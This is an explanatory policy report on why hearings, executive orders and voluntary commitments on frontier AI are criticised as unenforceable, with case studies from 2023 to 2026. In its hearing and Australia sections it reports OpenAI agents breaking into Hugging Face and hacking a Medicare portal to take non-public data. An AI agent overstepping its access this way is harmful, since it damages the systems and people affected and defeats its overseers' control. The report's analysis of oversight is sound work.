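# Why hearings, executive orders and voluntary commitments on AI risk are criticised as lacking enforcement

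## What enforcement means, and the instruments governments have used on AI

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about how companies should control and audit their most advanced AI models. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is not legally binding, so nobody can take a signatory to court for breaking the accord itself. It also sets no consequences for a breach (MercoPress, 2026, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*). Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks of AI would take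 legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

Since 2023, governments have responded to the risks of frontier models (AI models among the most capable at the time) mainly with hearings, executive orders and voluntary commitments. Critics say all three lack enforcement, by which they mean that nobody other than the developer (the company that trains the model) has the means to detect a breach of a duty and penalise it.

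Governments do have power over AI companies, and the critics do not claim otherwise. In June 2026 two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of US government action. Rasser (2026) used the episode in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* to argue for something between those two extremes. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also pointed out in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can treat a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception. The agency would then be enforcing an older statute and using the accord only as evidence.

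### The instruments and whom they bind

In a hearing, a legislative committee questions witnesses. A committee of the US Congress can compel witnesses to attend and refer them for prosecution if they lie, but a hearing cannot oblige a developer to change a model.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. It binds the agencies, but it reaches companies only where a statute already gives the president or an agency some power over them. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order that requires nothing of companies. MercoPress reported that he directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence, and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

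A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made at a government's request, that creates no new legal duty by itself. It binds only the companies that sign, and only as far as they, their customers or their investors care about keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that a company can decline to take part, claim to take part and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in a way that outsiders cannot check. They also see advantages in letting companies try different ways of reaching a goal and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. Voluntary commitments are one kind of soft instrument, a government or industry text that states expected conduct without a legal penalty for ignoring it.

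An agency rule is a regulation that a government department writes under a statutory power. It can bind companies within the limits of that statute. In November 2024, for example, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) issued a final rule on penalties in foreign-investment cases, which it could do because section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 covers them.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind companies that never agreed to it, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that if Congress required a developer to meet a safety standard, the government could enforce the requirement through the legal system, whereas the accord creates no offence and no fine.

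An executive order that draws on a statute can put duties on companies as well as on officials, so Wang and colleagues class President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with the EU AI Act, a statute, as a source of mandatory requirements.

### Five questions for every case

An instrument's name is therefore not enough to judge how enforceable it is. A statute can be too vague for anyone to break, while a company's voluntary promise can set an exact date. Five questions help distinguish the instruments.

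1. Is the duty specific enough that a developer could break it? In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised among other things to empower their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to name the conduct that would violate this. Before they could score anyone, Wang and colleagues had to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

2. Can an outsider verify compliance? The same researchers worked only from what companies had published. They concede that a company may have kept a promise and released no evidence of it, so a score of zero can mean a broken promise or mere silence.

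3. Does a named body have authority to act? Somebody has to be able to demand documents, order a change or bring a case. An office that can only receive reports has no way to act on a bad one.

4. What does a breach cost? Fines count, and so do lost contracts, a blocked release and damage to a reputation, although nobody can fix the size of the last in advance. The figure means little until one sets it against what the developer gains from the breach.

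5. Can the developer or the next government withdraw the text at will? A company can rewrite its own policy and a president can revoke a predecessor's order. Survival does not track legal force very closely, however. Trump rescinded Biden's order, while the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House had secured stayed formally in place.

### The CFIUS test

Connor Martin, once deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), has proposed a similar yardstick from his former field. CFIUS is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investment in American businesses for national security risks. It can let a risky deal go ahead on conditions, which it often writes into an agreement with the companies. Martin explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*,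 published on 1 October 2026, that the legal standard requires such agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

Martin then compared the White House accord with that standard and objected first to its verbs. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put controls in place. He says a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable, and would write "will" or "shall" instead. He found "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices. The wording is a little firmer than his account suggests, because the signatories also declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the commitment is to "robust" controls, and each company decides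 for itself what is robust.

The official standard is slightly looser than Martin's summary. According to CFIUS, its conditions must be "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow verification, and to enable monitoring and enforcement. A condition is effective if it would reduce the risk when the company complies. The other requirements concern whether officials can establish that the company is complying, keep checking over the years, and act if it is not. The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement, inspecting sites and reviewing reports from outside auditors. They often require the company to appoint a security officer, and they expect that officer to be available to meet them without other company representatives present.

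The two tests differ slightly. A duty could do well on all five questions and still be useless, because none of them covers whether obeying it would make anyone safer. The CFIUS test leaves out withdrawal, presumably because a statute backs every agreement.

A president set up the committee by executive order in 1975, and Congress only later wrote its membership, its power to review deals and its enforcement authority into law. Even then the committee rarely used its power to punish. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* lists two civil penalties through 2022, three in 2023 and four in 2024. The largest, $60 million, was against the telephone company T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. The smaller cases show more clearly how specific the duties are. One business paid $990,000 for twice failing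 to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Another paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of every independent director, which left nobody to carry out the security oversight its agreement required. For some first-time, inadvertent violations, officials send only a letter.

Two things limit the comparison with AI. Companies sign CFIUS agreements to clear deals that the president could otherwise prohibit, but no comparable approval depended on signing the accord. The penalties are also small relative to the money in frontier AI. Martin cites a Reuters report on a leaked Anthropic filing that put the company's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion; T-Mobile's penalty would be about 1.3 per cent of that. He thinks developers will slow down only if safety violations cost them more than slowing down would.

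### From a request to an enforceable duty

A company that runs no tests has not broken the rule "Companies should test their models," because "should" only expresses a view about good conduct. Martin's change of verb, to "Companies shall test their models," would put that company in breach. But a company could still comply by asking its model a dozen easy questions just before launch.

So the drafter has to name the company, the model, the test and the deadline: "Before releasing a frontier model to the public, its developer shall test whether the model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon." A real text would also have to define a frontier model, perhaps by the amount of computing used to train it, and set a standard for the test. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify what evidence is enough to show completion. To do that, the drafter can add a sentence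 that lets any official notice when a report is missing: "The developer shall send its methods and full results to the regulator 30 days before release."

A flattering report is harder to notice, so a rule can require an external auditor, meaning an outside body, to check the developer's work: "An auditor approved by the regulator shall repeat the tests and report to the regulator directly."

At this point the regulator may know everything and still be unable to act. Two more sentences address this: "The regulator may demand records and may forbid release until the developer complies." "A developer that releases a model in breach of this duty shall pay up to 2 per cent of its annual revenue." The percentage is invented, but the rule needs to specify one.

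How long these sentences would last depends on the instrument that contains them. In a developer's safety policy (published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them), they would last until the company rewrote them. In an executive order, they would last until a president revoked them, and the fine would need a statute anyway. A legislature has to pass them to prevent a company or president from undoing them alone.

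Each requirement added to make a text enforceable has a drawback. A test that the drafters specify now may miss dangers that emerge later, a 30-day wait delays a product, and the regulator has to employ people who can understand the results. Much of the appeal of voluntary texts is that they avoid these drawbacks.

### The cases by date

- 16 May 2023: A US Senate subcommittee questions Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about oversight of AI.
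- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- September 2023: Eight more companies, among them Nvidia and IBM, join the commitments.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- May 2024: Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- July 2024: Apple joins the 2023 White House commitments.
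- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on frontier models.
- March 2026: Trump presents a national legislative framework for AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
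- June 2026: Trump signs an executive order on the review of frontier models before release.
- August 2026: Leading AI companies meet officials at the White House about the regulation of frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and leaders of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

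## Legislative hearings and the bills that followed them

A committee of the US Congress investigates so that Congress can legislate. It can invite witnesses and ask for documents, and it can issue a subpoena if a request is not met. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks a charge of contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison, and lying to a committee can lead to up to five years.

The committee cannot impose either punishment itself. In a contempt case, the full House or Senate must vote to refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the president and may decline it. When the House held four of Donald Trump's former aides in contempt during its inquiry into the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the Justice Department charged two of them and declined to charge the other two. An AI executive who ignored a subpoena in 2027 would face prosecution only if Trump's Justice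 Department chose to bring charges. The Senate can also ask a court to order a witness to comply, but that takes time.

The majority party generally controls subpoenas as well, because a committee's chair or a majority of its members has to approve them. The minority mostly writes letters, which officials can leave unanswered. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the Trump administration about its "opaque" standards for judging a model's national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

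A hearing can help outsiders find out what a developer did, but forcing the developer to change a model, or fining it for training one carelessly, takes a law. Both chambers of Congress have to pass the same bill, and the president has to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

### Altman's two positions

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for regulation. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that failed to meet safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to audit the models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules on particular risky uses and saw no need for a new agency.

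Congress did not create the AI licensing agency that Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. That September, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a similar law, with an independent body to license developers. The framework was an outline, and neither chamber voted on it.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, moved much of the chamber's work on AI into nine private meetings with executives and other experts, called the AI Insight Forums. In May 2024 he and three other senators published the resulting roadmap, which called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most of the lawmaking to committees. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who campaign for AI regulation, complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on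 AI* that the roadmap had little about guardrails and that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the discussions. They list the bills that failed under Schumer despite support from both parties: on deceptive AI in elections, disclosure in political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data.

Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think meeting behind closed doors also contributed, because neither the press nor the public could learn much about the proposals or why they mattered. They may be right, but Congress has also held many public hearings, and those have not produced a law on frontier models either. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) counted four on AI in one week of September 2025.

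Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior government approval like the European Union's. Altman answered that it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had volunteered the idea of licensing, which is a form of prior approval. The two statements are not quite opposites, since someone could want a licence for the few most capable models and still object to the system Cruz described. Altman's change of position could not have had legal consequences, because the law punishes witnesses for false statements of fact, not for abandoning a policy they proposed.

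Later in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal turned part of their framework into a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme and fine those that released a model without doing so at least $1 million a day. It was one of several safety proposals that year, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

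Congress can pass laws about AI when the subject is narrower. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The act does not regulate how developers train or test frontier models.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. According to Hawley, Altman declined to appear before the Senate to discuss the incident (RedState, *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts*, 2026). Witnesses may decline an invitation to testify, but not a subpoena.

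Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described agents that can finish tasks that take human experts days. He said they work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Blumenthal dismissed the accord because a company could simply stop being "morally bound". The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

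Hawley wants companies to pay for the damage their AI agents do. He compared AI developers with other manufacturers, who are liable when a faulty product hurts someone, but his planned bill is narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, it would make a company liable if it designed an agent "in a reckless fashion", and a user liable for deploying one recklessly. In ordinary product liability, an injured person can often win by proving that the product was defective. Recklessness is harder to prove because the plaintiff usually has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

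RedState, a conservative opinion site, objected that the person who commits a crime should answer for it, and that Hawley's approach resembles suing a carmaker because a robber used its car to get away. This argument works well enough against a bill that punishes developers for what hackers do with their products, but not for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself in its own evaluation. The site also objected that heavy liability would slow American companies in a race with China. That objection applies to both situations, and several Republicans at the hearing raised similar worries.

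Under liability law, too, enforcement would come after the harm. A court can award damages after an agent has crashed a hospital's computers, and the prospect of paying them may make developers more careful beforehand, as Hawley predicts. But liability law gives no official the power to look at a model before release.

### What the 2026 bills would require

Other members of Congress have written bills that would give officials that power. Most date from the days after 21 July, when OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

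| Bill | Duty on developers | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Submit advanced models to federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access before release | At least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents, accept outside review | Civil or criminal penalties; suspension in an emergency |
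| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Keep the technical means to shut a system down | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Avoid reckless design of agents | Lawsuits and criminal charges |

Warner's bill has the most exact deadline. A developer would have to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A missed deadline would be easy to detect, but reporting of safety incidents would stay voluntary, as Curi (2026) noted in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. The minimum fine is also low. A developer that kept an unregistered model on sale for a year would owe at least $36.5 million, or 0.8 per cent of Anthropic's reported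 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. At the rate in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would owe $365 million, or about 8 per cent.

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) has come closest to a bipartisan consensus. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and introduced it on 23 July. Its duties grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license private organisations to assess how developers handle risk (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan wants civilians in charge, and Nolan quotes her as saying that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", which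 is where Warner's bill would put the testing.

The bill's strongest power would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary could do this only if the activity presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". That is a high bar, and a secretary who waited until a catastrophe was plainly imminent might act too late.

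Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill. Its main request for improvement was that the government be able to push companies to fix gaps in their precautions early. It likes the rest of the design, in which competing verifiers work to one public standard and the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose assessments turn out badly. Regulators would not have to write a fixed testing method into law. However, developers that can choose their verifier may prefer a lenient one, so the risk of losing its licence would have to outweigh the business a verifier could win by being lenient.

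A breach of the standard itself may also be hard to prove. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the draft from which the bill came, defined acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk partly by a model's anticipated benefits. A developer accused of doing too little could therefore answer that its model will do a great deal of good. It would be much easier to punish a developer for a missing report or audit.

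The wider draft ran to 269 pages, and its authors split it up because a single bill would have needed as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the pieces cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, had pushed for that committee to debate and amend the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face breach, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte, who called it "a frustratingly slow process", was hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

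### The objection of 29 September

The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if nobody objects. On 29 September, a few weeks before the midterm elections, Warner asked for consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He had introduced it with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Cruz objected, according to an account from Warner's office that Belmore (2026) published two days later in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

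One senator's objection blocked only the shortcut, and Republican leaders could still have scheduled a debate and an ordinary vote. That would have taken days of Senate time and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes to end the debate. The Senate then left Washington, and Warner did not expect it back before the elections.

At an earlier Commerce Committee hearing, Cruz had described government guidance documents on AI as "something out of Orwell", and IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* concluded that he regards even testing regimes as unnecessary at best. Yet in September he was negotiating a safety bill of his own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that people close to the talks thought it was the only realistic chance of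 a law before the midterms. On 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that Congress had almost run out of time to act. On the morning of Warner's attempt, the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the negotiators might not even introduce a bill.

The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI legislation could not be rushed, and Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported.

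### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republicans remain in charge until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The outgoing Congress declined to pass restrictions on AI, and Democrats plan many new bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

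The Democrats have large majorities, but not large enough to legislate alone. In the Senate they would need four Republican votes to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among lawmakers on a bill in early December. Some want safety standards and continuous independent evaluation, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. They also disagree about whether a federal law should displace state laws, which may split the bipartisan coalition behind the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan was rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte, who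 had not accepted the changes. A stricter bill might please more Democrats but lose the Republican support it needs.

Control of the committees will matter sooner, because a majority can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas they would print. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect questions about how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards.

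### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI about a breach of Australian government systems. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses official emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

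OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

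On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and opened with an apology. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said staff had not gone straight to ministers because they treated the matter as technical and contacted their technical counterparts, which he called "not good enough". He said OpenAI would now notify victims of a breach even before it fully understood what had happened, and would support a law making such reports mandatory. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) summed up his evidence as an admission that the company's first responses "fell short".

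The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027, but none of these is a penalty. OpenAI still seems to have changed its conduct. Kwon told the committee that the company had reported another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It made that report the week before the hearing, so the questioning cannot have caused the change. The prime minister had made the Medicare breach public in late September, and the embarrassment, or the prospect of the hearing, may have prompted OpenAI to act faster. If there were a duty to report within a fixed time, Australia would not have to depend on embarrassment or hearings.

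### What hearings can still achieve

Defenders of hearings can point to this exchange. Kwon had to answer follow-up questions in public, and Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. A company's press office can ignore a reporter who asks for such details. Witnesses can also be prosecuted for giving false evidence to a committee, so their testimony carries more weight than an announcement on a company's website. But demanding records may be a better way to find out what happened than questioning witnesses. The fullest account of the Medicare affair came from almost 100 pages of documents, which a minister released at a senator's request seven weeks after the hearing. These also exposed the government's own delays.

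Hearings are also supposed to put a subject on the agenda, but in 2026 other events did more to put AI risk there. Before Hawley's hearing, Warner had introduced his July bill on the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, and the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher had largely prompted the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune.

The best argument for hearings is that they can lead to regulation in the longer run, as they have in other industries. The Senate's inquiry into Wall Street after the crash of 1929, which the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora led from 1933, exposed abuses by the largest banks. Congress passed the Securities Act that year and created the Securities and Exchange Commission the next. In 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. None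 of them went to prison for it, but a federal judge used the testimony in 2006 when she found that the companies had defrauded the public. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009, 15 years after the hearing.

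## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, two months after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight commitments on AI. Unlike an agency, which would have required an act of Congress, the commitments needed only the companies' agreement and took effect at once. Biden called them "real" and "concrete", as quoted a year later in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

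### What the companies promised

The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains these commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a model to see what harm they can get it to do.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees.
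4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The wording of several of these promises makes them hard to break. Companies would "work toward" sharing information, which a company could claim to be doing after attending a single meeting. They would only "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. In red-teaming they would "give significant attention to" biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself, but the text does not define that phrase. None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in its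 tests.

Other passages are firmer. The companies "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property and allow access only to people who need it for their jobs. They also "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Anyone can notice a missing report, although the company could reply that the release was not significant or the model was out of scope.

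### The scope clause and the later signatories

The July 2023 commitments that mention particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. The clause therefore exempted every model the public was already using, and it offered no way to measure overall power. It also left unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the latter, a company could avoid the testing and reporting duties by staying slightly behind its best competitor. The list of named models suggests that the White House meant July 2023.

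Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Few of them were building rivals to GPT-4, so the July clause might never have covered anything they made. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". If IBM released a model that beat all of its own earlier ones but not GPT-4, the September wording would require IBM to red-team it and publish a report, which the July wording would not. The September version still exempts a small, cheap model weaker than its maker's best, however many people use it.

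The White House loosened the text elsewhere. Companies now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company such as Stability AI, whose image generator is unlikely to copy itself, but each company decides what is relevant. Red-teaming and information sharing also had to be consistent with privacy law and "contractual obligations". A company could therefore promise a business partner confidentiality and then cite that promise as a reason not to share what it knew about a risk.

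It is not clear that the first seven companies ever adopted the September wording. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version.

Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

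### No monitor, and an easy exit

The White House did not assign any agency or outside body to check whether the companies kept their commitments. According to an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) published on the day of the first announcement, some of the commitments called for outside oversight of AI systems but did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable.

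The companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but they could easily change that intention. The clause also does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that California's law or the European Union's has already released it. President Trump left the commitments in place when he revoked Biden's executive order, which had no downside for him because no agency was enforcing them.

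By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed several of the commitments from its website, including its pledges to share information about managing risks and to research bias. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the change and that Anthropic appears to have given no notice of it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The public found out where Anthropic stood only because a private group was watching its website and an executive chose to answer.

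### The first anniversary

In July 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to a summary in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but could not tell what the commitments themselves had changed.

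Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work, told Transformer he thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman said even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment". Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

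### Scoring 16 companies

In August 2025 Wang and colleagues published a much more systematic assessment of all 16 signatories. They took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators directly from the commitments, using two to seven indicators for each. For example, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name the team and publish evidence that it had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks.

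The researchers set a cut-off of 31 December 2024 for company documents and ignored leaks and press reports. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model. They began with each company's main documents, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find others.

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored all of them separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call the initial agreement substantial, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. This supports the critics, because a company reading the same wording may also be unsure whether it has complied.

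A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators that it met. OpenAI had the highest:

| Commitment | Indicators | Met by OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 17% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 64% |
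| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 53% |

OpenAI's score of 25 out of 30 is 83.3 per cent. Averaging its eight commitment scores instead would give 85 per cent, because a commitment with two indicators would count as much as one with seven.

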